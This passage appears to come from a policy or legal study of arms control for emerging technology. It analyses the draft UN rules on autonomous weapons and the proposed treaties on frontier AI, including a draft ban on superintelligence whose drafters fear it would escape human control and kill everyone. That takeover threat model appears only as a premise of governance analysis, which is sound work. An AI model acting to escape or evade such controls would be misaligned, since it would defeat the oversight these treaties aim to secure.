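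Accounts differ on how far the United States shares the blame. Løvold blames both Russia and the United States. The diplomats in The Guardian's report accused Russia of deliberate obstruction, but thought the American delegates were seeking a text everyone could accept. Both accounts could be true if Washington opposed a commitment to a treaty but wanted the talks to continue.

A CCW protocol binds only the states that accept it, so Russia and the United States could have let the others negotiate one and then declined to join. They may have fought negotiations so hard because a treaty can still affect a state outside it. *Considering a Legally Binding Instrument on Autonomous Weapons* (Trumbull, 2024), by a law professor and former State Department lawyer, lists the harms to the United States as damage to its reputation, trouble operating alongside allies who had accepted the rules, and a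 stigma on weapons that the treaty did not prohibit. Wide acceptance of a treaty could also help its rules become customary international law.

### Routes to a rule

Supporters can keep working toward a protocol under the CCW. It would be fully binding on the states that accept it. Russia, China, India, Israel and the United States would all have taken part in writing it, which gives it the best chance of governing the armies that matter most. But this route is slow, and any party can veto the result. The CCW adopted its last protocol in 2003, and under the new mandate one party could block the draft in 2028 or refuse to let it become a treaty.

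Article 8 of the CCW may offer a way round the deadlock. A party can propose a new protocol in writing to the UN Secretary-General, who asks all the others for their views. If a majority agrees, currently at least 65 parties, the Secretary-General must call a conference open to every state. Seventy parties had supported negotiations by September, according to Human Rights Watch, and Panama suggested that month that states explore this option. An open conference would also please countries outside the CCW, which were excluded from the closed talks. Egypt's delegation shouted at the conference president over this exclusion on the last day. But adopting a protocol would be harder than convening a conference, because states must adopt it in the same manner as the Convention itself. They adopted the Convention without a vote in 1980, so an opponent could argue that it still has a veto. Some of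 the seventy may also hesitate to force a conference on the major military powers.

Outside the CCW, a group of willing states could write a treaty under their own rules, as others did for landmines and cluster munitions, or the General Assembly could start negotiations by majority vote. Amnesty International UK called for such a process after an earlier round of CCW talks ended without agreement. Such a treaty could be as strict as its supporters liked, and could ban weapons that target people. It would bind its parties as firmly as any CCW protocol.

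The states that stayed out would weaken a strict treaty of this kind. Trumbull expects it to have little practical effect on military powers for the foreseeable future, because autonomous weapons, unlike landmines, could give them a large advantage in speed. Trumbull adds that the treaty might end the discussions in Geneva and make armies outside the treaty less open about what they do. South Africa wants a negotiating mandate but warned against moving the subject out of Geneva, since several sets of rules could deepen the divisions. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states left the mine ban because of the Russian threat, and would have the same reason to stay out of a treaty on autonomous weapons that Russia had not joined.

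Non-binding guidance is the quickest route. In 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, in which governments promise measures such as legal reviews, testing and training. More than fifty states endorsed it within two years, though not Russia or China. No parliament has to ratify such a text, governments can revise it as the technology changes, and states that refuse a legal duty may still be willing to describe good practice. But a government could drop its promises without notice, and other states would have no legal claim if it broke them.

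States can also combine binding and voluntary rules. Switzerland is open to a package of legally and politically binding parts, and Norway wants any mandate to allow guidelines as well as prohibitions. The CCW's protocol on explosive remnants of war already combines binding articles with a voluntary annex of best practice. Such a package could put a few general duties into law and leave the technical detail in voluntary guidelines, which are easier to update. But it could also let a reluctant government move every difficult rule into the voluntary part.

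### Procedural duties instead of a ban

Trumbull argues that the content of the rules affects who will accept them as law. Weapons can be autonomous to different degrees and in different functions, such as navigation or choosing targets, and even a weapon that cannot always recognize civilians may be lawful to use where there are none. That makes it hard to define in advance which weapons to ban. A general duty to keep "meaningful human control" avoids this problem, but the United States and others reject the phrase as too vague.

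Trumbull therefore favours procedural duties. A treaty could require states to review each weapon before use, repeat the review when they use it in a new environment, test it thoroughly and train the people who operate it. The United States, India and the other military powers outside Additional Protocol I have no treaty duty to review new weapons. A binding treaty limited to procedures would create new legal duties for these states, which would probably not join a ban.

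Many governments oppose a treaty containing only procedural duties because they fear it would make autonomous weapons respectable. A new duty to review weapons would also be as weak as Article 36 unless the treaty required states to report the results. The argument for procedural duties assumes that states outside the protocol would accept such a duty. The United States might, since it already reviews its weapons under its own policy and would give up little. Türkiye's statement about "must" suggests that it would resist.

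## Do the draft rules define autonomous weapons and human control clearly enough?

Whether the rules on autonomous weapons become a treaty or stay voluntary, they will achieve little if their wording lets each army conclude that they do not apply to it. The report that the Group of Governmental Experts adopted in September 2026 contains the wording agreed so far, which consists of a definition, a few prohibitions and a requirement of human judgement. The definition is fairly clear, with one large exception, but the requirement of human judgement is much less clear.

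The UN's disarmament office lists the final report as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3 (UNODA, 2026). Unless another source is cited, the rules quoted below come from an earlier complete draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December 2025. ("LAWS" stands for lethal autonomous weapon systems.) The account of later changes relies on what the chair and delegates said on the record from 31 August 2026 onwards, and on organisations that followed the talks. Paragraph numbers changed between drafts, so one delegate's paragraph 36 may be another's 35, but the definition was paragraph 25 throughout the final session.

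### The definition, clause by clause

Delegates call paragraph 25 a "characterization", which commits them to less than a definition would. Its December version describes a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, choose and attack a target "without intervention by a human operator" in those tasks.

Because the text refers to a combination, an autonomous weapon need not be a single machine. A radar on a hill, software on a laptop and a missile on a truck can together form one. The December draft required the parts to be "functionally integrated". Israel found that phrase ambiguous and possibly too broad, and on 31 August the chair proposed replacing it with "operate together".

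The system must also perform all three tasks. RSIS's *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) cites LUCAS, an American attack drone used against Iran that February, to show that the problem is no longer theoretical. LUCAS navigates by itself towards a target and explodes on impact. If its crew chose the target before launch, the definition does not cover it, because the drone only navigated there by itself.

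A person can launch an autonomous weapon and tell it what to look for. Under the December draft, a system still counts as autonomous even if its operator sets "the parameters of the target(s)", such as the shape of a tank or the signal of a certain radar.

The most useful clarification came on 4 September, hours before the group adopted its report. The chair, Robert in den Bosch, put on record that the words "is capable of" apply to the whole definition, according to a United Nations transcript. The purpose for which a state designed a system and the system's primary function therefore do not matter, so a government cannot exclude an armed drone by calling it a reconnaissance aircraft. The group had considered proposals to use those two tests but did not adopt them. Ireland had warned that "designed to" would open a loophole. The protocols on blinding lasers and incendiary weapons support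 that warning, since both let a state argue about what its designers intended.

Delegates debated the word "lethal" at length. Many saw no need for it because, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* summarizes, the law of war does not classify weapons by whether they kill, and an autonomous weapon can also injure people or damage objects. Others, including Greece and Israel, wanted the definition to mention "lethal force". The compromise keeps "lethal" in the name but still covers systems used in ways that kill nobody, such as an autonomous weapon sent only to destroy an empty radar station.

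The last clause allows states to change the definition later and possibly exclude "certain types of systems", so a government that objects to the definition covering one of its weapons can still ask for an exemption.

### Targets that a human has already chosen

The second sentence of paragraph 25(a), added since the December draft, excludes a system from the definition when the people planning, deciding on or carrying out an attack determine "the specific target or specific group of targets". Without some such exception, the definition might cover ordinary guided missiles that steer themselves to a target after launch.

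The word "group" makes the definition difficult to interpret. The chair explained on 4 September that it means a grouping the attackers have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they have identified, and not a category of targets from which the system picks what to attack. The definition therefore covers a weapon that can attack any tank, but not one limited to particular tanks the attackers have identified.

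The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records a debate three days earlier in which Norway gave examples. Norway treated an enemy vehicle with a known licence plate as a specific target, and a convoy of enemy tanks moving down a certain road as a specific group, even if nobody has singled out each tank. But if an operator names three enemy soldiers in different parts of the battlefield, Norway thought the weapon stayed within the definition, because the three are not together in space and time. The chair's explanation does not include that condition, so three scattered soldiers picked by the attackers could count as a grouping the attackers had "themselves determined". Careful readers could therefore still disagree about this case.

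Bangladesh wanted to change the order of the words to "a group of specific targets", so that a human would have to determine every member of the group. Panama, Colombia and New Zealand also favoured or accepted this order, according to the United Nations transcript of 31 August. The difference matters for types of weapon with a long history. CNAS (2021), an American security think tank, describes a missile designed to carry six submunitions up to 190 miles and release them over a group of armoured vehicles that a human had chosen. Each submunition would then find and attack a vehicle without further human involvement. Bangladesh's order would have kept such a weapon within the definition, while the chair's order leaves it out if the attackers had a particular formation in mind.

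Ireland called the exception a loophole for another reason. The longer a weapon operates and the further it travels, the less reliable the operator's original judgement about the target becomes. A convoy that carried only soldiers at noon may include ambulances by evening. Brazil therefore proposed that the attackers must also determine the moment and circumstances of the attack. China objected that some weapons since the First World War have been set off passively, so their operators cannot know the moment of attack in advance, and that the change would classify many ordinary weapons as autonomous. Singapore pointed out that nobody can "determine" the weather or what the enemy does, and suggested that attackers should take account of the "anticipated circumstances".

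Delegates disagreed about whether the extra words would narrow or widen the exception. Israel opposed them because they made the exception harder to use, while Belgium feared that they would help autonomous weapons escape the definition. Israel's reading is better, since adding a condition to an exception narrows it. The explanation that the chair put on record on 4 September mentions neither time nor circumstances.

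### Three weapons under the definition

A loitering munition is a small aircraft with an explosive charge that circles over an area until it finds something to hit. It meets the definition of an autonomous weapon if its operator tells it to attack any armoured vehicle in a certain valley, but not if the operator directs it at one column on one road.

An account of fighting in Libya, which the ICRC reproduces in its online casebook, describes drones and munitions such as the Kargu-2 that hunted down supply convoys and retreating troops and needed no data link to their operators once programmed. It could be hard to tell afterwards whether the operators had chosen a particular convoy or only described what a convoy looks like, because the wreckage would look the same. Any record of the difference would be in the operators' orders and software.

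This example also reveals a tension within paragraph 25. The main clause classifies a system by what it can do, but the exception depends on what the attackers decided for a particular mission. The same munition can therefore be an autonomous weapon in one mission and an ordinary one in the next. That may be workable for rules on the conduct of attacks, because a commander knows what the order was. It works badly for duties that apply before any mission, such as testing. A sensible government would test the munition as an autonomous weapon because it can act as one, but a reluctant government could use the exception to argue that it doesn't have to.

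A ship's defensive gun that fires on incoming missiles is a simpler case. Once the crew switches it on, the gun detects, tracks and shoots at whatever matches its description of a missile, since the crew may not have time to approve each shot. It therefore counts as an autonomous weapon. Meeting the definition does not make the gun unlawful, and the gun would probably satisfy most of the rules easily because it stays on its ship, it aims at plainly military objects, and the crew can turn it off. Governments that own such guns may still want to use the clause on excluding certain systems. Türkiye has already stated on record that it reads the text as allowing autonomous functions for self-protection, within limits that a human has authorized.

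The third case is a drone whose operator must approve each strike. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) divide human control into five levels, and this drone is at the third. At the first two levels a human chooses the target, with or without suggestions from a program. At the third, the program selects the target but a human must approve the attack. At the fourth, the program attacks by itself unless a supervisor stops it, and at the fifth no human is involved after the planning stage.

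Approval is an intervention, so a drone that cannot fire without it is outside the definition. But if the crew can turn off the approval requirement, the drone is capable of attacking alone, and the main clause covers it even if the crew never changes the setting. The government could still argue, for each approved strike, that its operator had determined the specific target. That argument is good if the operator studied the image and made a decision, but weaker if the operator approved forty suggestions in ten minutes, because the program then largely determined the targets. Paragraph 25 sets no minimum for the time or information an operator needs.

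### What the prohibitions add to existing law

Many governments favour a "two-tier approach", which bans some autonomous weapons and regulates the others. The December draft's prohibitions mostly repeat international humanitarian law (IHL), which limits how wars are fought.

| Prohibition in the December draft | Existing law | What it would add |
|---|---|---|
| Using systems that cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate or cannot otherwise comply with IHL | The Hague Regulations, Additional Protocol I and custom | Nothing |
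| Attacking civilians or civilian objects with such systems | Additional Protocol I and custom | Nothing |
| Using systems whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL" | The ban on indiscriminate attacks | Possibly a clearer duty to foresee the effects |
| Making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring systems that cannot comply with IHL, except a minimum for training and countermeasures | No general ban; Article 36 requires only a review | A ban on possession |

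The fourth prohibition would have changed the most, and the chair removed a later version of it on 3 September because delegations could not agree on which verb to use.

The third rule is the most interesting of those that remain, because unpredictability distinguishes many autonomous weapons from a rifle. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) treats this rule as a practical application of the ban on indiscriminate attacks. SIPRI (2023) found general agreement that a user who cannot reasonably predict a weapon's effects will struggle to obey the law, but no agreement that unpredictability should be a ground for banning a weapon, since much depends on where an army uses it. The draft avoids the dispute by adding "as required by IHL in the circumstances of their use", so a munition too erratic for a city may be acceptable over an empty sea. That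 is reasonable, but the rule then forbids only what IHL already forbids.

Repeating the law still has some value, because governments can then no longer use the excuse that old rules do not fit new machines. But it leaves the hardest legal questions unresolved. IHL requires an army to direct each attack at a specific military objective. SIPRI reports that some lawyers think a specific objective can be a class of targets, while others insist that, for autonomous weapons, it must be one particular target. On the stricter view, sending a munition to find any tank in a valley is already illegal. The experts' text describes and regulates that kind of weapon, which suggests that its use can be lawful. But the text does not settle the point, and a government could fairly say that it had not given up the stricter view.

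### Human judgement and control as a standard

The December draft requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control" so that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law. Taken alone, the phrase would give a commander almost no guidance. The draft lists measures that states "should" take to give it content:

- Operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal questions.
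- Make sure that those responsible can adequately anticipate and control its effects, partly by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks.
- Prevent the system from significantly changing its own mission parameters, for example by learning during the mission.
- Make sure that someone can deactivate it in time, or build in a way for it to destroy or disable itself.
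- Keep it within a defined perimeter and use it only against "military objects".

Separate paragraphs recommend realistic testing, training, understandable controls, and steps against automation bias, the tendency of people to trust a machine's suggestion too readily.

These measures differ in precision. An engineer can check whether a munition has an off switch, or whether its software can rewrite its own target description in flight. The second measure names four things to limit but gives no limits. Suppose one army lets a munition search five square kilometres for twenty minutes, and another lets it search five hundred square kilometres for two days. Both have restricted the area and the duration. An army that set no limit at all would breach the measure, but otherwise the choice of limits is left to each army's judgment.

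States weakened the text in several ways between December and September. The restriction to "military objects" was gone by July, according to the ICRC. According to Human Rights Watch, the final version also no longer mentioned ethical considerations, the design and development of weapons, or international law beyond IHL. The chair later summarized the scope slightly more broadly, as "international law applicable in armed conflict", which could include human rights law. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had proposed some "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the preparatory meeting.

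The group also dropped the words "predictability", "reliability", "explainability" and "traceability" from the text before it adopted its report. The chair was still trying to keep them on 3 September. According to that day's transcript, United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he acknowledged that some delegations did not regard these concepts as agreed legal terms, and said he had added an explanation of what each requires. None of the four words is exact, but predictability and reliability at least refer to things a laboratory can measure, such as how often a system mistakes a tractor for a tank. The chair's later summary refers instead to a requirement that the weapon's use and expected effects "can be understood", and it is hard to see how a weapon could fail to meet it.

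The chair tried to tighten some of the language. He used "material" in place of words such as "substantially", which he thought had "a certain level of unhelpful ambiguity", though lawyers may doubt that "material" is less ambiguous.

Another change, in word order, may matter more than it appears to. The December draft refers to "human judgement and control", but by September both the chair and Türkiye's delegate were referring to "control and human judgment". Read strictly, "human" in the new order describes only the judgement, so a government could argue that an automatic safeguard counts as control. Few governments may press this argument, since Human Rights Watch still understands the text as requiring human control and Russia accepts that humans must control these weapons. Drafters could prevent it by repeating "human" before "control".

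Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest a more exact method, which would require one of the two highest levels of control by default and permit lower levels only through specific rules that state the conditions. States could, for instance, allow the fourth level for a ship's gun that fires only at missiles, and require the second for any attack in a town. Such rules would give a commander much more guidance than "context-appropriate" does. They would also need regular revision, and governments that struggled over "shall" and "should" would probably take years to agree on them.

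### The two rules the ICRC wants to add

The ICRC supported the July draft as a basis for negotiations but wanted any treaty to go beyond existing law in two ways. The treaty would prohibit developing or using autonomous weapons that can be triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, or whose target profile otherwise represents a person. It would also restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars.

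It argues that a machine is unlikely to be able to attack people in realistic combat without a serious risk of killing civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also predicts that such weapons will spread to police forces, criminals and terrorists. Its argument for the second rule is that a lawful target may become a civilian object before the munition reaches it. An army may lawfully attack a civilian bus that is carrying troops, but the bus may be back on its normal route when the munition finds it. A tank is much less likely to change in this way.

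Both rules would make the text more precise, because they replace a judgement about each attack with a question about the target profile. A reviewer could check what the sensors look for before the weapon leaves the factory. The first rule also covers weapons "designed or used" in the forbidden way, so a state could not rely on its designers' good intentions.

Some cases would remain difficult. A munition that homes in on a handheld radio's signal targets an object, but a person is usually holding the radio. A pickup truck with a mounted machine gun is military in its use, but governments could disagree about whether it is military by nature.

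The definition leaves a more serious gap, because both of the ICRC's rules apply only to autonomous weapons as paragraph 25 describes them. A drone might carry a photograph of one enemy commander and search a city for that face. The attackers have determined the specific target, so on a literal reading the drone is not an autonomous weapon, and the ban on targeting people does not cover it. The ICRC would need to narrow this exception as well, perhaps with Brazil's condition about circumstances.

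The same exception means the second rule would restrict armies less than it first appears. A house that serves as a command post is not a military objective by nature, so the rule would bar munitions from searching for such houses. But an officer who had identified a particular house could still send a self-guiding missile at it, because that missile would fall outside the definition. The rule would mainly stop armies from using machines to determine which ordinary-looking objects have become military objectives.

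### Who would interpret the rules

The United Kingdom's delegate expected the text to "engender discussions in other environments, including legal and technical environments" about what its principles mean. The text assigns nobody to interpret them, so their meaning would be left to such discussions.

States would apply the draft rules mainly through their own weapons reviews. The December draft recommends that states review autonomous weapons before using them and again after significant changes. It also encourages states to exchange practices voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. By September the paragraph on reviews used "must", but Türkiye interprets this as adding no new duties. These reviews are also a poor test of the human control standard, because the government that wants the weapon decides how much control is enough. Russia wants to make this a principle,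 with states deciding the "specific forms and methods" of control.

The rules on accountability follow the same pattern. The December draft requires each state to have "effective internal mechanisms" for investigating incidents that may have broken the law. In September the chair had cut a related paragraph to what he called its essence, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters". An army that suspects it has killed civilians would investigate itself and could keep the findings private.

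The experts did not propose a court, an inspectorate or a technical panel. Any such body would need evidence that governments do not want to share. It would have to see the mission orders, the weapon's logs and perhaps its software to decide whether a human had chosen a convoy as a target. Türkiye has already objected to any duty to share source code.

Some informal sources could help lawyers interpret the draft rules. The chair's explanation of paragraph 25 is on record, and if states later put the same words into a treaty, lawyers could cite it as part of the drafting history. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, such material can confirm a meaning or resolve an ambiguity, but it ranks below the text and the parties' own agreements. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research has also prepared a field manual of realistic land, sea and air scenarios, each with legal questions,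 and it ran workshops on them for delegates during the last session. Like the ICRC's commentaries on the Geneva Conventions, this work can persuade military lawyers but does not bind them.

### Scoring the draft

The first row below rates the experts' text as it stood in September 2026. The other two rows estimate what would change if states adopted that text as a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, or adopted it with the ICRC's two rules.

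| Version | Binding force | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' text | Very low: it creates no duties, though it repeats some that exist | Low to moderate: a workable definition with a wide exception, and an open standard on control | Very low: each state reviews its own weapons |
| Same text as a protocol | High for the states that accept it | Low to moderate | Very low |
| Protocol with the ICRC's rules | High, probably for fewer states | Moderate: two checkable limits beside the open standard | Very low |

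The definition alone could justify a higher rating, because the chair's explanation settles many ordinary cases. The rating for the whole text is lower because most of its practical effect depends on what counts as enough human judgement.

Abbott and colleagues' ranking would put the experts' text near the Group of Seven, at the soft end. A binding protocol with the same words would rank with the 1985 ozone convention, whose parties soon added exact limits. Parties to a protocol on autonomous weapons could begin more modestly, with an annex of agreed examples that they revise at each meeting. Norway's examples of a licence plate, a convoy and three scattered soldiers would be a good start, though the parties would have to agree on how to treat the third.

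## How do proposed treaties on frontier AI compare on the three features?

A treaty on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, would mainly forbid something nobody has built, whereas negotiators on autonomous weapons have to describe machines that armies already use. The most detailed draft aims to prevent artificial superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, because its drafters fear it would escape human control and could kill everyone. Researchers wrote the drafts, and governments have so far accepted much weaker commitments.

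### Why the object is hard to name

A laboratory can test whether a gas is poisonous, and an inspector can count the mines in a depot. An AI model, however, is a large file of numbers that anyone who has it can copy, and looking at the file does not reveal what the model can do. Developers often find this out by testing the model after training, which is too late to enforce a rule against making it.

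The general purpose criterion lets the Chemical Weapons Convention cover poisons that nobody has invented yet, but it would not help much in a treaty on frontier AI because it depends on what the holder intends. A company might build a superintelligence by accident, or in the hope of curing diseases. Its purpose would be peaceful, but the drafters think the danger would be the same. The proposed treaties therefore restrict earlier steps that inspectors can measure, above all training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model.

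### The core ban

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose fifteen treaty articles with commentary. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction.

Article I commits each party not to develop or deploy superintelligence, or try to, and to prevent anyone under its jurisdiction from doing so. Article II defines superintelligence as AI capable enough that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could safely test whether a system meets this definition, so on its own it would be a poor one for a treaty. Under the draft, any unauthorized AI development that breaks the numerical limits in Article IV is therefore presumed to be an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the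 developer intended.

The result resembles the Chemical Weapons Convention, which pairs a broad ban with exact lists, but the AI limits matter much more than those lists do. A chemist can show that an unlisted substance is a poison, but if a developer stays under every AI limit, an accuser would have to show that the work "materially" advances toward superintelligence, which experts could easily dispute.

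Most of the duties are in the present tense, so a party "does not develop" superintelligence. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) quotes a second version of Article I that says "Treaty" instead of "Agreement" and "shall not develop" instead of "does not develop". Delegates in Geneva argued over verbs, but the difference probably matters little here, because the inspections and the withdrawal clause make sense only if states mean to bind themselves.

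A bigger omission is that none of the fifteen articles deals with ratification or reservations. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state could then try to join with a reservation that excludes, for example, its military data centres. The other parties would have to argue about whether the reservation defeats the agreement's purpose.

### Limits on training, chips and research

The limits on training depend on how much compute a developer uses.

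| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developers show their code and data in advance, use only approved techniques, and need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden, unless the new agency makes an exception, for instance for medical technology |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |

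These limits are low, since between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. People could keep using those models, but nobody could train a successor of the same size. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but they argue that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training. A fixed limit may also become less meaningful as training methods improve.

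The limits on chips support the limits on training. Within 120 days, each party would have to place every cluster more powerful than sixteen H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. In realistic use they perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. An unmonitored cluster of that size would therefore take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP, where training starts to need approval, and two years to reach 10²⁴, where it is forbidden.

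The rules on research are much less exact. Article VIII restricts improvements to general-purpose AI that would "significantly increase" its abilities toward superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the compute it needs, along with work on better AI chips. It does not restrict research on specific applications, such as drug discovery. The text does not settle whether a team may publish a more efficient way to train protein models if the method also works for language models. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a paper on enforcing such bans, deliberately leaves open where restricted research begins.

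Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as guesses and leave the exact definition of an AI chip to an annex that does not exist yet. They also concede that their definition of AI may be too broad and could include spellcheckers.

### Two governments on the council

The draft would create a Coalition Technical Body that coordinates inspections, approves chip transfers, and can order a pause in a training run. An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would supervise it.

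The agency's head could immediately change the compute limits, the maximum size of an unmonitored cluster or the definition of restricted research if waiting would be dangerous. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention took twenty months to add Novichok nerve agents to their lists.

The Council acts only by consensus, and each member can veto the agency's decisions. The draft therefore delegates far more authority over some parties than over others. If Brazil and the agency disagreed about whether a laboratory was doing prohibited research, an outside body could rule against Brazil, but in the same dispute with the United States, the Council could find a violation only with the American vote.

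Under the draft, a party that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Council can then take up the case. If it finds a violation, it can impose extra monitoring, require a state to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend force. The draft has no clause encouraging parties to take disputes to the International Court of Justice, though the commentary notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention has one.

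Inspections of suspected secret sites show the same pattern. Scher and colleagues took the idea from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. Their AI draft instead allows an inspection only if its whole Council agrees, so the United States and China could each block one on their own territory. The two would then have to rely on permanent inspectors at declared data centres and on their own intelligence agencies, much as Washington and Moscow relied on satellites.

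The commentary describes the Council as emulating the Board of Governors of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. That treaty has no board, so the intended body is presumably the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA's board has 35 members and can decide by majority, so a UN Security Council with only two members would be a closer comparison.

The Council could also amend the agreement for all parties, because amendments take effect once its members agree. Other parties may only make recommendations. Under the Montreal Protocol, a majority can impose tighter limits on a state that voted against them, but that state had a vote.

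### Leaving, and the use of force

The withdrawal clause repeats the "extraordinary events" wording of the Partial Test Ban Treaty, but requires twelve months' notice instead of three. During that year the withdrawing state must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. A government could still decide for itself to leave, but it would first lose the chips and equipment it probably wanted to use outside the treaty.

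It could also still face military force. Article XII lets any party take "Protective Actions" against a state or company on credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence, whether or not the state is a party. These include sabotage by hacking and military strikes on AI hardware. They must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. The acting state must publish its reasons and may not use the actions to seize territory or change a regime.

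Combined with the presumption in Article II, this clause extends to ordinary commercial work in countries that never joined. If a company in such a country trained a commercial model with slightly more than 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft would treat the work as an attempt to build superintelligence, which is the ground for Protective Actions.

The drafters promise more in this clause than a treaty can deliver. They base it on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article applies where "an armed attack occurs", and most lawyers would not count training a model as one. Parties can agree among themselves not to retaliate, but they cannot sign away the rights of a state outside the treaty, and the Charter overrides any treaty that conflicts with it. Scher and colleagues reply that states take such actions anyway, and cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear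 sites in June 2025, which are evidence that states might act this way but not that the law allows it.

### What the draft copies

Most of the other mechanisms have a precedent in arms control:

- The opening commitment and the preamble follow the Non-Proliferation Treaty.
- The numerical limits follow the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.
- The monitoring of factories and data centres draws on the American-Soviet missile treaty of 1987 and on the IAEA, which operates more than 1,400 surveillance cameras around the world.
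- The procedures for clarifying disputes come from the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Scher and colleagues warn that precedent shows only that states have accepted similar mechanisms, not that these would work for AI. Precedent is weakest for the research ban, where they rely mainly on domestic law. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, for example, made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it.

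The draft would rate high on binding force. It is high on precision for compute and chips but low for research, where disputes would be hardest to settle. It is high on delegation for most parties but low for the United States and China. If only those two joined, it would resemble the American-Soviet arms treaties, which Abbott and colleagues rated high on binding force and precision and low on delegation.

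### Other proposals

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a shorter treaty in 2023. Its main provision is a worldwide cap on compute, above which nobody may develop AI, and parties would negotiate later to set up an agency to enforce it. The cap is easy to understand, but until the agency existed, each government would police its own companies. In the same year, Miotti, Jason Hausenloy and Claire Dennis proposed delegating far more. Only an international body, the Multinational AGI Consortium, could develop the most advanced AI, so states would delegate the dangerous work itself as well as the rules about it.

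In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumes a compute cap like the one Scher and colleagues propose and asks how it should end. Finke looked at agreements including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Washington Naval Treaty, and found none that sets out conditions for ending the whole treaty. Finke recommends a fixed period of restrictions, during which an organization that the parties create at the start would work out the conditions for safe development. Scher and colleagues suggest such conditions, including a record of solved safety problems over several years, in their summary of the agreement but not in its articles.

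The two proposals also differ on withdrawal. Finke suggests four months' notice, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre so far took to build, so that parties could respond before an outsider overtook them. With twelve months' notice, they would respond too late. Finke assumes that parties cannot reliably prevent or predict an outsider's growth in computing power, while Scher and colleagues expect to control the supply of chips and stop outsiders by force if necessary. If chips get past export controls, Finke's shorter period makes more sense, though it would give the remaining parties little time to react to a member that leaves in order to race.

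### The case for a strong body, and the objections

The text of a research ban will always leave some cases unclear, and AI methods change within months. If nobody has authority to interpret the ban, each government will read it in its own favour, as armies read the Hague rules on gas. Article XII makes such self-serving readings more dangerous, because a government that believes a rival has broken the rules may attack. Scher and colleagues set deadlines in hours and days in the hope that states will wait for a ruling first.

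They also think a single violation could be irreversible. Downs and colleagues found that treaties which demand a lot can survive if parties punish cheating afterwards. Punishment would come too late if the first successful violation were irreversible, so only a body that detects preparations early would help.

This argument depends heavily on the danger being as great as the drafters believe. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI outperforms people at every task. A government that thinks the risk is much smaller would consider monitoring researchers' jobs grossly disproportionate. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component* says that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book advocating a ban, argues much less fully that a treaty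 is the best remedy or that states must adopt one now.

Sovereignty is the most obvious objection. Finke expects governments to change their views on AI faster than their views on other policies, so they will want a way out, and they are more likely to violate a treaty that leaves them too little freedom. Finke gives the IAEA as an example of a partial answer. States accepted its inspectors, an unprecedented intrusion at the time, because they feared nuclear war more. This answer depends on a fear that few governments yet feel about superintelligence.

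Companies and armies would worry more about secrets. A developer that wants to train a medium-sized model must let the agency examine all of its code and data. Inspectors may not carry storage devices away, and sensitive military sites could get more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors. But Article IV also lets the agency demand a copy of the finished model, and Article X requires it to pass everything it receives to Washington and Beijing unfiltered. Article XIII denies parties access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees. The draft does not settle which article prevails, so a French company, for example, could not be sure whether its model would be passed on without its consent.

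The third objection is that the most powerful members would control the body. Scher and colleagues answer that no agreement can work without the United States and China, that a small council can react quickly, and that it can admit new members. This explains why those two need a veto, but not why nobody else should have a vote. The Montreal Protocol requires separate majorities of developing countries and of all other parties. Negotiators could borrow from it by requiring both the Council's consensus and a majority of the remaining parties for amendments. That would slow down amendments, but the agency could still make urgent changes for thirty days.

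Vetoes could also paralyse the system if relations between the two powers broke down. The agency could not get a new limit past the thirty-day mark, order an inspection or condemn a violation, and the rest of the world would still have to obey the existing rules.

### What governments have accepted

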